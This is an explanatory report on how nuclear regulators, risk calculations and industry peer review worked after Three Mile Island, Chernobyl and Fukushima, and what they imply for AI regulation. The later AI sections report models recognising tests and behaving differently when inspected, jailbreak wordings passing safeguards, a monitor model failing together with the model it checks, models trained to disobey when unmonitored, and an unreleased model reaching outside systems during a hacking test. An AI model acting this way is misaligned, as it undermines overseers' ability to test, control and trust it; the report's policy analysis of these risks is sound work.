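The NRC's inspection office concluded that the Three Mile Island accident would not have happened if the operators had followed their procedures. The NRC had approved the operators' training and the control room, so it had an obvious interest in blaming the operators. The Kemeny Commission replied that the procedures were inconsistent and misleading, and that the operators had not realised for more than two hours which procedure applied.

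The Kemeny Commission, which investigated the Three Mile Island accident, recommended replacing the five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with a single administrator from outside the agency. President Carter kept the five-member structure but gave the chairman more power. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

### Chernobyl

The first international account of Chernobyl came from the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel that advises the head of the IAEA. INSAG could not compel anyone to testify. In August 1986, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the reactor had exploded because of an unlikely combination of rule violations by its staff. INSAG found this explanation plausible, did not try to develop alternatives, and published it the next month.

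Six years later, the panel revised its conclusions in INSAG-7, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), and put far more of the blame on two features of the reactor's design.

1. **Steam.** In most reactors, the chain reaction weakens if the cooling water boils. In the state this reactor had reached, more steam strengthened the reaction, which produced more heat and more steam.
2. **Control rods.** Operators stop a reactor by lowering rods that absorb neutrons, the particles that sustain the chain reaction. Here each absorber had a length of graphite below it. When a fully raised rod started down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs neutrons better than graphite does, so the reaction there grew stronger before the absorber arrived. Full insertion took 18 seconds.

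The emergency shutdown could therefore cause a power surge. According to Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl who led the Soviet regulator's investigation, the operators pressed the shutdown button because their test was over, and the power surged only afterwards. He told Nuclear Engineering International that the designers knew about the steam problem before the first reactor of this type started up. The problem first appeared at a Leningrad reactor in 1975, but by his account the designers did practically nothing about it. Tests at a plant in Lithuania revealed the fault in the rods in 1983.

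Steinberg's team was investigating the reactor's design bureau and the institute that supervised the reactor's science, and both refused to release the recorded data. A senior judge let the team copy the evidence from the criminal case, which the Supreme Court kept in a separate room because the papers were radioactive. The team found that several accusations against the operators were false, and that some of the rules they had supposedly broken were introduced after the accident.

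Steinberg had reason to defend his former colleagues, but in 1991 the design bureau and the supervising institute signed a second report that broadly agreed with his. *Three Decades after Chernobyl* notes that INSAG-7 still gave some weight to the operators' errors, and that later writing on the accident rarely reflects the revised account.

Before the accident, the Soviet regulator could do little about any of this. It had become a separate body only in 1983, a decade after reactors of this type began running. The ministry responsible for the design also built the country's nuclear weapons, and Steinberg describes the ministry as immune from outside oversight. The government wanted nuclear plants quickly so that it could export more oil and gas, and Soviet factories could make parts for this reactor more easily than the large steel vessels a safer type needed. INSAG-7 found a poor safety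 culture throughout the Soviet design, operating and regulatory organisations. "Safety culture" means, roughly, the habit of putting safety ahead of other goals. According to the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the phrase first appeared in INSAG's 1986 report, which had accepted the Soviet account of the operators' actions.

### Fukushima

The Japanese government, the Japanese parliament, a private commission, the Atomic Energy Society of Japan and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), each held an inquiry into the Fukushima accident (International House of Japan, 2026). The parliamentary inquiry was the first of its kind in Japan's constitutional history. Its ten members, led by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, could ask parliament to use its powers to obtain documents. They interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in July 2012.

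The Japanese parliament's inquiry into the Fukushima accident called it "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator. It found that by 2006 the regulator and TEPCO both knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. The regulator neither ordered protection against this nor told the public. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a wave there could reach 15.7 metres. The reactors stood about 10 metres above the sea, and the company had prepared for a wave of roughly 6 metres. TEPCO gave the regulator the new figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

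Japan's main nuclear regulator belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power, and it relied on the utilities for much of its technical knowledge. In the early 1990s, a second safety body studied whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power, and asked the utilities to help write the reasons why plants didn't need to. Kurokawa's commission called this relationship regulatory capture. In September 2012, Japan replaced both bodies with a new regulator outside the economy ministry.

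The Fukushima inquiries disagreed about the physical cause of the accident. The parliamentary commission thought the earthquake might have damaged important equipment before the tsunami arrived. TEPCO blamed the tsunami, and later studies by the new regulator and the IAEA largely supported that view. In his foreword to the English edition of the commission's report, its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, also blamed Japanese habits such as deference to authority. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected that if culture explains the accident, nobody in particular is responsible.

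### Davis-Besse again

By 2002 the NRC had had more than twenty years to act on the Kemeny Commission's findings. That March, workers at Davis-Besse found a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining roughly three-eighths of an inch thick remained, and it was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure.

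In August 2001 the NRC had told the owners of vulnerable plants to check for such cracks by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it shut the reactor for refuelling in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but settled on a shutdown in mid-February. The agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, concluded in December 2002 that the staff had made that decision in large part to spare the company money. The NRC's chairman disputed this.

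An NRC task force found that the agency and the industry had not followed up earlier reports of cracking and acid leaks at other plants. Inside Davis-Besse, rust clogged air filters so quickly that workers changed them every day or two, and NRC inspectors knew of some of the symptoms but did not recognise the cause. FirstEnergy also bears much of the blame, because it later admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the condition of the lid.

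Still, workers at Davis-Besse found the hole because the NRC had demanded an inspection. The case is evidence both for and against the regulator, because its oversight worked, but late and with little margin.

### A regulator in every case

All four plants had a regulator, so none of these accidents shows what happens without one. To varying degrees, each regulator was not independent enough, did not know enough and handled warnings poorly.

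| Event | Independence | Knowledge | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Separate agency with some of the AEC's old outlook | Had studied large pipe breaks more than small leaks | Staff concerns never reached the plants |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Separate on paper, too weak to overrule the designers | Depended on the designers | Designers left known faults largely uncorrected |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Part of a ministry that promoted nuclear power | Depended on the utilities | TEPCO held back its 2008 estimate for almost three years |
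| Davis-Besse, 2002 | Separate agency, but allowed a delay that saved the owner money | Inspectors did not recognise the symptoms | Nobody followed up leaks at other plants |

Only the Japanese regulator was part of a body that promoted nuclear power. The other regulators were already separate in law, so legal separation is not enough to prevent a serious failure. A regulator also needs the expertise to check what a company tells it and a way to get a junior inspector's warning to other plants.

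### Hindsight, missing successes and politics

Kemeny's staff found the warnings about stuck valves by working backwards from the Three Mile Island accident, and they did not count how many other warnings in the NRC's files had come to nothing. If there were thousands, missing one is easier to excuse. This objection applies less to the Davis-Besse memo than to most of the warnings, because its writer described something that had already happened and correctly predicted the consequences.

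The tsunami estimate is more debatable because it rested on an earthquake forecast that experts disputed. In 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted three former TEPCO executives of criminal negligence, finding that they could not reasonably have foreseen such a wave. In 2022 a civil court ordered former executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen for failing to act, but a higher court overturned that ruling in 2025. Judges who studied the evidence for years disagreed, so the danger was probably less obvious in 2008 than the parliamentary report makes it seem.

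Inquiries also study failures and leave out the plants where the same faults did no harm. Three Mile Island's trainees scored above average, so trainees at many other American plants, which did not melt down, probably understood their reactors no better. The Onagawa plant had the same captured regulator as Fukushima and was closer to the centre of the 2011 earthquake, but its owner had built it almost 15 metres above the sea, and its reactors shut down safely. France's nuclear regulator remained part of the government ministries until 2006, while the state built one of the world's largest reactor fleets, yet no French accident has been as serious as Three Mile Island. A weak or dependent regulator does not make a disaster inevitable, and a cautious owner sometimes makes up for it.

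Political pressure distorted the findings most in the Soviet case. Steinberg says the institute that prepared the Vienna account had already identified the control rods as the cause. The pressure was milder in the United States, but Devanney argues in *TMI Lessons* that neither Kemeny's report nor a second one, paid for by the NRC, was fully independent. He calls both reports factual but says they went easy on the people responsible. The NRC's inspectors, the Soviet delegation and TEPCO all spoke for organisations with something to lose. The first two blamed operators, and TEPCO blamed the tsunami. This gives some reason to believe an inquiry more when it criticises the organisation it belongs to, as the NRC's inspector general did.

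### Evidence that independence prevents accidents

The IAEA's *GSG-12 Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety* treats a legally based, independent, well-funded and technically competent regulator as a fundamental requirement. The inquiries make this advice plausible by showing how a lack of independence led officials to ignore particular dangers, but they don't show that accidents are rarer under independent regulators.

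To test whether independent regulators make nuclear power safer, researchers would have to define independence before looking at any country's safety record. They could ask who appoints the regulator and sets its budget, whether its staff can check a company's calculations, and whether it has ever closed a reactor against the owner's wishes. They would then score every country with reactors, including those that have had no serious accidents. Meltdowns are too rare for a useful comparison, so researchers would have to count smaller failures, such as a loss of backup power, and allow for the age and design of the plants.

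Even then the figures could mislead, because a strict regulator finds and reports more faults than a lax one and may look worse as a result. Researchers could more safely count events that are hard to hide, such as sudden shutdowns, which grid operators record independently. They could also compare plants before and after a country separates nuclear regulation from promotion, as the United States did in 1975, France in 2006 and Japan in 2012. But Japan's reform followed an accident that had shut down nearly all its reactors, so a comparison there would show little about the effect of independence.

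## Nuclear risk calculations and numerical safety limits for AI

Meltdowns are too rare for anyone to judge a reactor by its own accident record, so engineers calculate how likely one is. Several AI researchers want AI companies to make a similar calculation and show regulators that the result is below a set limit. The nuclear method, probabilistic risk assessment, combines the failure rates of a plant's parts to estimate how often the plant will have a severe accident. *WASH-1400*, a history written for the NRC (Bartel, 2016), describes the method as a way to determine what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be.

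Early reactor designers picked a set of believable faults, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, and designed the plant to survive each of them, without calculating the overall probability of a disaster. In 1953 the head of statistics at General Electric's Hanford site, where the company ran weapons reactors for the government, proposed calculating that probability from the small malfunctions that would lead to a disaster. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic figures. Its staff struggled to imagine every path to failure, and its statisticians and engineers lacked each other's expertise. In the 1960s a contractor gave the Atomic Energy Commission odds of a catastrophe between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion a year. The agency thought the range too wide and the odds implausibly low, and never published them.

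### How the calculation works

Analysts begin with an initiating event, a disruption to normal operation such as the loss of the main water supply. They draw an event tree that runs forward from this event and branches according to whether each safety system works or fails. Every path ends with the reactor core either safe or damaged. To estimate how likely a safety system is to fail, they draw a fault tree, which runs backward from the failure to the combinations of faults that could cause it. For example, if water can flow through either of two open valves, both must close to stop it, but if there is only one pipe, a closed valve or a failed pump is enough.

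Analysts take the failure rates from tests, maintenance records and similar equipment elsewhere, and use expert judgement where data are missing. Adding up the frequencies of all the paths that end in core damage gives the core damage frequency, which is the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor per year.

Suppose a plant loses its main water supply 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. It has two emergency pumps, A and B. Either can cool the core alone, and each fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, the core damage frequency is

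0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000 a year. Now suppose that one in ten of pump A's failures has a cause that also disables pump B, such as a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both. In the other nine cases, pump B still has its own 1-in-100 chance of failing:

0.1 × 0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109

That is about 1.1 in 10,000 a year, eleven times the earlier figure, and the shared cause accounts for more than nine-tenths of it. Making pump B ten times as reliable would only reduce the total to about 1.0 in 10,000. Sending a different mechanic to each pump would reduce it far more.

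Shared causes of failure are common in real plants. At Three Mile Island, closed valves blocked the water from all the emergency feedwater pumps for the first eight minutes of the accident. In 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cables that served many of the safety systems.

### The Rasmussen study and the Lewis review

The first full risk calculation for commercial reactors was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975). Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led a team of about 60 people for three years, and the work cost about $4 million. The team analysed two reactors in detail and put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. This was higher than many experts had expected, but the team thought most melts would do less harm than people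 feared. With 100 plants running, they estimated an individual's chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion a year, compared with 1 in 4,000 for road accidents. They said their probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of about five.

After complaints from Congress that the study had made its conclusions look too certain, the NRC asked seven experts, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain that the margins of error were too narrow, but could not say by how much. They found that the data were thin, the treatment of failures with shared causes was inadequate, and some of the statistical methods were wrong. They also doubted that fires and earthquakes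 added as little risk as Rasmussen's team believed. Other mistakes made reactors look more dangerous than they were. For example, the team gave operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, as the staff at Browns Ferry had done.

The study's defenders accepted part of this criticism. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on earlier reviews by the utilities' research institute, argued that the risk estimate was most likely 12 times too high. It also found that the error margins were too small by a factor of 13.

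In January 1979 the NRC's chairman sent Congress a statement (Hendrie 1979) in which the agency withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. The NRC supported wider use of the method in the same statement, though newspapers reported it as a retreat from the whole study. The agency also told its staff that they could still use the figures to compare designs if they took account of the criticisms.

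The Three Mile Island accident happened ten weeks later. It involved a small leak, an interruption to normal running and human error. Rasmussen's team had ranked all three among the main contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and inspection priorities did not reflect this. The accident greatly improved the method's reputation, although one accident could not show whether the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was right, and neither of the reactors the team had analysed was of the Three Mile Island type. The NRC later commissioned a new study of five plants and, having learned from the first study, formed a special committee to review the draft in 1989. In 1995 it formally endorsed the use of risk assessment in regulation.

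### The NRC's numerical goals

The accident also pushed the NRC to say how safe a reactor should be. In 1980 its advisory committee proposed numerical upper limits that no plant could exceed, each paired with a lower goal to aim for. The policy the NRC adopted in 1986 contained only goals. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* gives their history.

| Risk | Numerical goal or benchmark |
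|---|---|
| Prompt death from a reactor accident, for an average person within a mile of the plant | No more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents |
| Death from cancer caused by the plant, for people within 10 miles | No more than 0.1% of the risk of death from cancer with other causes |
| Core damage | Less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| Large release of radioactive material | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor per year |

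The limit is 0.1 per cent of other risks, which is much stricter than a 0.1 per cent chance of death. Rasmussen's team put an American's chance of dying in any accident at 1 in 1,600 a year. By that estimate, a reactor may add no more than 1 in 1.6 million to that annual risk.

In the United States these numbers are goals rather than legal limits, although people often describe them as limits. In 1990 the commissioners decided that the calculations were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards, and they later told staff to write into the policy that safety goals are "goals" and not limits. Companies applying to build newer designs must submit a risk assessment, but the licence depends mainly on detailed rules about design, testing and containment. Some other countries set formal limits.

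The NRC also left sabotage out of the goals because it saw no basis for measuring the risk, and relied on security measures instead.

### Predicted and observed meltdowns

When Rasmussen's team published its estimate, American commercial reactors of the kind it studied had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without any fuel melting. That record was a weak check on the estimate. When nothing has gone wrong in a given number of years, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about three divided by that number. For 200 reactor-years, that limit is 3 in 200, or about 1 in 67 per reactor-year, which is about 300 times the rate the team calculated.

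The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. The observed rate depends on what counts as an accident.

| What counts | Number | Approximate rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Severe accidents worldwide, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Reactors with severe core damage worldwide | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| The same five, plus partial melts near Detroit, at Lucens in Switzerland and twice at Saint-Laurent in France | 9 | 1 in 2,200 |
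| Severe accidents in the United States, over about 5,000 reactor-years | 1 | 1 in 5,000 |

If Rasmussen's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year were right for every reactor in the world, we would expect one severe accident so far, with about an 8 per cent chance of three or more. The record therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the worldwide rate has been higher than the estimate, which Rasmussen's team never claimed applied to Soviet reactors. For the United States alone, the estimate implies a 22 per cent chance of at least one severe accident by now, so Three Mile Island is only weak evidence against it.

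Three accidents damaged five reactors because one tsunami disabled the cooling of three reactors at Fukushima. A calculation that treated their failures as independent would have put the chance of three meltdowns in one week at almost zero.

Japanese utilities now calculate core damage frequencies of roughly 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million a year for their operating reactors. No one can check figures this low against experience, because the world's 400 or so reactors would need more than 2,000 years to accumulate a million reactor-years.

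### Proposals for AI

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a regulator list the main dangers from advanced AI and set a maximum acceptable probability for each. Developers would have to show that their risks were below these limits, rather than the government having to prove them dangerous. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, 1 in 100,000 for AI escaping human control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. *Taking control* (2023) proposes banning development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer can provide such evidence.

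Both papers cite nuclear safety as a precedent. Wasil and colleagues write that reactor designs must show a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 years, but in the United States that figure is a benchmark rather than a requirement. Reactor licensing is a strong precedent for the burden of proof but a much weaker one for a required numerical limit. The NRC declined to adopt such a limit even with decades of pump and valve records, and it would not assign any number to sabotage, the nearest nuclear equivalent to someone using AI to make a weapon.

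The suggested limits also lack a unit. The NRC's figures are per reactor per year, but a limit of 1 in 100,000 could apply per year, per model or per company. If the industry released 30 models a year and each carried a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 3,300.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark have compared the risks that regulators accept from reactors with the far larger risks that AI leaders say they are running. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. The lower figure is 1,000 times the NRC's benchmark for core damage, which can be fairly harmless, as it was for the people living near Three Mile Island. It is 100,000 times the guideline for a large release.

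But Amodei's figure is one person's judgement. Lewis and colleagues thought judgement could produce good probabilities, and gave the example of horse racing, where the final odds match the results closely over the long run because the people who set them have seen so many races. Nobody has that kind of experience with AI catastrophes. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous AI is, but better evidence of a double standard, because a developer who carries on despite believing the risk is 10 per cent is accepting odds that no reactor regulator would.

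AI companies have mostly avoided numerical limits. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with written policies, which typically list dangerous abilities and the safeguards the company will add if a model acquires them. In September 2026 OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules that were also "capability-based" (Lehane, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) suggests combining numerical limits with this approach. Companies would set an acceptable level of risk, use it to decide which abilities are too dangerous without further safeguards, and then base most decisions on tests for those abilities, because abilities are easier to measure than risk.

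### Whether AI has failure rates

An AI model is easier to test repeatedly than a reactor. To be 95 per cent confident that something fails less than once in 100,000 attempts, a tester needs about 300,000 attempts without a failure. No one can put a reactor through 300,000 emergencies, but a company can send a model that many requests in a short time.

A failure rate measured in a test applies only to requests like the ones in that test. A pump faces much the same demands every time, whereas people who want to misuse a model keep looking for wording that gets past its safeguards. One successful wording can then spread to thousands of users. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that models were highly vulnerable to such attacks. Models also change every few months, so a failure rate may be out of date before anyone has finished measuring it.

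The rate of harmful answers also doesn't measure how often disasters would occur. To calculate that, an analyst would have to estimate how many people want to build a biological weapon, how many of them would ask a model for help, and how many of those would succeed only because of the answer. Pump records contain no comparable information, and the estimates would be mostly guesswork.

### Models that recognise a test

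Unlike pumps, AI models might behave better when they are being inspected. Wasil and colleagues cite early evidence that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, and in 2025 Anthropic reported that one of its models often commented on being tested. If a model acts differently when it recognises a test, 300,000 good results may be weak evidence of how it will act in use.

AI safeguards can fail together, as the two pumps can. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and uses a second model to catch any that get through, and each fails once in 100 attempts. Multiplying the two rates gives a combined failure rate of 1 in 10,000. But if the second model is a copy of the first, a request that gets past one may well get past the other, and the true rate could be close to 1 in 100. A developer who multiplies the failure rates of several safeguards should have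 to show that they fail for different reasons.

One way round the problem would be to inspect the model's internal workings. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving a developer's researchers a set of models that behave identically in tests, some of which have been trained to disobey when their inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring them. The researchers would try to identify the deceptive models from their internal workings alone, which would give the inspection method a measurable error rate. In 2024, though, Wasil and colleagues found no case in which research on model internals had added much to an argument that a model was safe.

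### Whether anyone can list the accidents

Any accident path that analysts leave out of an event tree adds nothing to the calculated risk. Lewis and colleagues called a complete list of paths impossible in principle, so they asked for good reason to think that the missing ones were minor. This turned out to be achievable for reactors. Robert Budnitz, a member of the review group, said 40 years later that Rasmussen's team had not missed any important accident sequences, although some of its frequency estimates were inaccurate. It helped that the team had detailed drawings of the plants and that a reactor does only one job.

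A general-purpose AI model has no comparable drawings, and its makers often discover what it can do only after training it. They also do not know what people will use it for. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened its controls after an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal test of its hacking skills, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A list of possible accidents that covered only the period after release would have left out this incident, which, like the Chernobyl accident, began during a test.

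The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf has argued that developers should define where and how an AI system will operate before they assess it, as engineers do in other industries. This would work reasonably well for a system that reads hospital scans, because analysts could list the ways it might misread a scan and what a doctor would do next. They would have no obvious point at which to end such a list for a chatbot that will answer almost anything. Only narrow AI systems currently come close to meeting the conditions for a nuclear-style calculation.

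### Safety cases without reliable numbers

Supporters of affirmative safety know that the numbers are missing. *Taking control* concedes that AI experts do not yet know how to show that a system is safe. The supporters' best reply is that developers should still have to argue that their systems are safe, using a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer states a claim, such as that a model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, and sets out the evidence and assumptions behind it, so that a critic can see which step is weakest.

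The history of WASH-1400 supports this reply. Lewis and colleagues recommended using the method even where data were poor, to map the possible accidents and state the limits of knowledge "without pressure to quantify". Rasmussen's team had already shown the value of this by finding that the largest contributor to core-melt risk in one type of reactor was a valve problem. The industry fixed it in the plants concerned, and the repair was worth making whether the overall risk was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000.

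There is also evidence against relying on safety cases. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case had been completed the year before, but the official review found that it failed to identify the danger that caused the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe and had treated the document as paperwork. AI companies would be under similar pressure to reach a conclusion that lets them release a model.

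Guerra and Khlaaf, in an analysis for the AI Now Institute, criticise plans to have language models draft the safety documents for new nuclear plants. They argue that the purpose of drafting these documents is for engineers "to reason and understand the safety of the plant", and that a machine-written draft defeats this purpose. The same objection would apply to an AI company that had its own model write its safety case.

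A safety case also needs a reader who can find its flaws. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that governments build enough expertise to check companies' claims, which the regulators at Three Mile Island and Fukushima lacked. Until they have it, regulators could do as the NRC instructed in 1979 and rely on comparisons instead of absolute figures. For example, they could ask whether a new safeguard stops more attacks than the old one did on the same model. Comparing a new model with an older one would be less reliable, because the new model may simply be better at recognising the test.

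## Industry peer review after Three Mile Island

A regulator's inspectors often know less about a plant than the people who run it, as NRC inspectors did at Davis-Besse. After Three Mile Island, the Kemeny Commission told the nuclear industry to police its own standards of excellence alongside strict government rules. Two months later, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which supplies some of the missing expertise by having utilities inspect one another's plants. Several people now want AI companies to create a similar organization.

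### Why utilities cared about one another's accidents

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), based on well over a hundred interviews, is the fullest account of INPO's early years. Its title echoes a speech in which Walter McCarthy, chief executive of Detroit Edison, told other utility heads that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Taylor and Wolak (2012) explain this dependence in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*. Electricity can also come from coal or gas, so the public can give up nuclear power if it gets frightened enough. A utility in Michigan could run its reactor perfectly and still lose it because of an accident in Pennsylvania. A reckless bank does not put every other bank at risk of permanent closure, because governments think the economy cannot do without banks.

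Most utilities in 1979 also had a local monopoly, so a utility that learned how to prevent a valve from sticking would lose no customers by telling one in the next state. Even so, utilities had shared little information before the accident. Rees found that people in the industry remembered each company as an island or an "independent barony", so the cohesion that INPO relied on came after Three Mile Island.

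### How a plant gets its grade

The best short description of an INPO inspection comes from a body that was investigating something else. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, a presidential commission looked for a model that oil companies could copy. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, found that INPO was inspecting each of 66 nuclear sites every two years, in these steps:

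1. **Preparation.** A team of about 20 people spends two weeks studying data from the plant. A third of them are permanent INPO inspectors, and a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest join for that inspection only and must come from other companies.
2. **Visit.** The team spends two weeks on site. It watches operators handle emergencies in a simulator and, where it can, watches the plant start up or shut down.
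3. **Report.** The inspectors take another week or two to write up their findings and go over them with INPO's president. The plant replies with a list of what it will fix.
4. **Sharing.** INPO posts useful lessons on a private website for all its members, without naming the plant.
5. **Grading.** Each site gets a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year INPO's president shows all the grades to the utilities' chief executives in a closed room.

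About 40 per cent of sites got a 1, INPO's best grade, and most of the others got a 2. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain himself on the spot. A plant that got a 5 had to shut down, but INPO had not given that grade since the late 1980s. One chief executive told Rees that seeing the grades "kind of hits you right between the eyeballs", and called the system management by embarrassment.

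INPO at first sent its reports to the whole industry. Rees read dozens of them and concluded that the inspectors were softening their language because the chief executives who paid for INPO were nervous about what the reports might reveal. INPO then began giving each report only to the plant's owner, and its head later said that discussions became more candid. But this secrecy also prevents outsiders from comparing INPO's grades with what later happened at each plant, which would be the most direct test of whether its inspectors can identify dangerous plants.

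INPO also accredits utilities' training programmes for operators, whose training was a weak point at Three Mile Island. It can judge them partly because it pays industry salaries, which a government agency usually cannot do. In 2010 it had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million. Each utility contributed according to how many reactors it owned.

### Insurance and the shared liability pool

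Membership of INPO is voluntary, but an owner that left could lose insurance that federal rules require. The NRC requires owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each site to pay for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, only one company sells it, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own jointly. The insurer looks at INPO's grades and charges well-run plants less. An owner that left INPO would have to show the insurer that someone else was checking the plant just as thoroughly, and the oil spill commission thought the insurer's board would soon discuss whether to stop covering the owner.

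Harm to the public outside the plant comes under a different scheme, the Price-Anderson Act. Each site carries $500 million of ordinary liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion across the 95 reactors. If a court found that this was still too little, the owners could face a surcharge of up to 5 per cent, and after that Congress would decide what to do.

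Suppose an accident does $3 billion of damage to the public. Insurance pays the first $500 million, which leaves $2.5 billion to divide among 95 reactors:

$2,500 million / 95 = about $26 million per reactor

US law divides the cost of an accident equally among reactors, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS, 2025), so a company with 20 well-run reactors would owe about $526 million for another company's accident. The owner of the damaged reactor would owe $26 million for that reactor. A careless owner would also lose the plant, but the liability pool itself does not charge careless owners more than careful ones. The pool therefore gives owners more reason to watch each other than to be careful themselves.

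The pool alone did not produce peer review. Congress created the pool in 1975, when owners could owe at most $5 million per reactor, but the utilities did not start inspecting one another until after the meltdown at Three Mile Island. Even that accident did not draw on the pool, because the insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, about half of the ordinary insurance then available. A worse accident could exhaust both the ordinary insurance and the pool. Japan's government puts the cost of Fukushima, including the cleanup, at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion.

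### Peach Bottom

INPO cannot close a plant. In December 1984, its inspectors began reporting serious problems at Peach Bottom, Philadelphia Electric's plant in Pennsylvania. They blamed managers for not enforcing standards, and found much the same on a visit a year later. Zack Pate, INPO's president, wrote a stern letter to the company's chief executive and then met him in private. According to Three Mile Island Alert (TMIA), a campaign group that has collected documents on the case, one INPO evaluation listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in how the staff did their jobs. TMIA also quotes Pate as warning the chief executive that nothing would improve "until you personally acknowledge the need" for change.

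On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant to shut down. Operators had been sleeping on duty, playing video games and fighting with rubber bands and balls of paper. Pate called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", according to TMIA's *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom*. Philadelphia Electric sent the NRC a plan for reopening, but an industry panel convened by INPO condemned it and criticized senior management so strongly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The new managers carried out INPO's reforms, and the reactors restarted in 1989.

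This story is weaker evidence of INPO's power than people in the industry make it out to be. After more than two years of complaints from INPO, the operators were still sleeping on duty. Peer pressure got results only when the plant could earn nothing until the NRC let it reopen. INPO did contribute a judgement from fellow executives that the fault lay at the top of the company, which the regulator would have found difficult to provide. A board can dismiss a regulator's criticism as bureaucratic more easily than it can dismiss criticism from the people who run the best plants in the country.

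### Whether the plants got safer

American reactors have improved greatly since 1979 on commonly cited measures. A plant's capacity factor is the electricity it produces in a year as a share of what it would produce at constant full power. Taylor and Wolak report that the American fleet's average rose from less than 50 per cent in the early 1970s to almost 91 per cent in 2010. The rate of unplanned shutdowns fell faster after Three Mile Island than before it. INPO's own performance index, which includes emergency shutdowns, almost doubled between 1995 and 2004. The oil spill commission reports that the rate of radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its 1980s level.

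A high capacity factor is good evidence that a plant rarely breaks down but weaker evidence that it is safe, because an owner can also raise output by putting off a repair. The owner of Davis-Besse kept the reactor running by postponing an inspection, and two decades of INPO reviews had not found a hole in its lid.

The timing isn't clear evidence that INPO caused the rise in capacity factors either. The average was 56 per cent in 1980 and 58 per cent in 1985, according to the US Energy Information Administration, so it barely rose in the first five years of peer review. Most of the rise came in the 1990s, when much else was changing.

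| Change | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| New NRC rules on training, control rooms and emergency plans | From 1979 |
| State schemes that paid owners more for higher output, such as the one for Diablo Canyon in California | From the 1980s |
| Fewer companies running reactors, from 45 in 1995 to 25 | By 2012 |
| Sale of about half of all reactors to companies that compete on price | Late 1990s and early 2000s |

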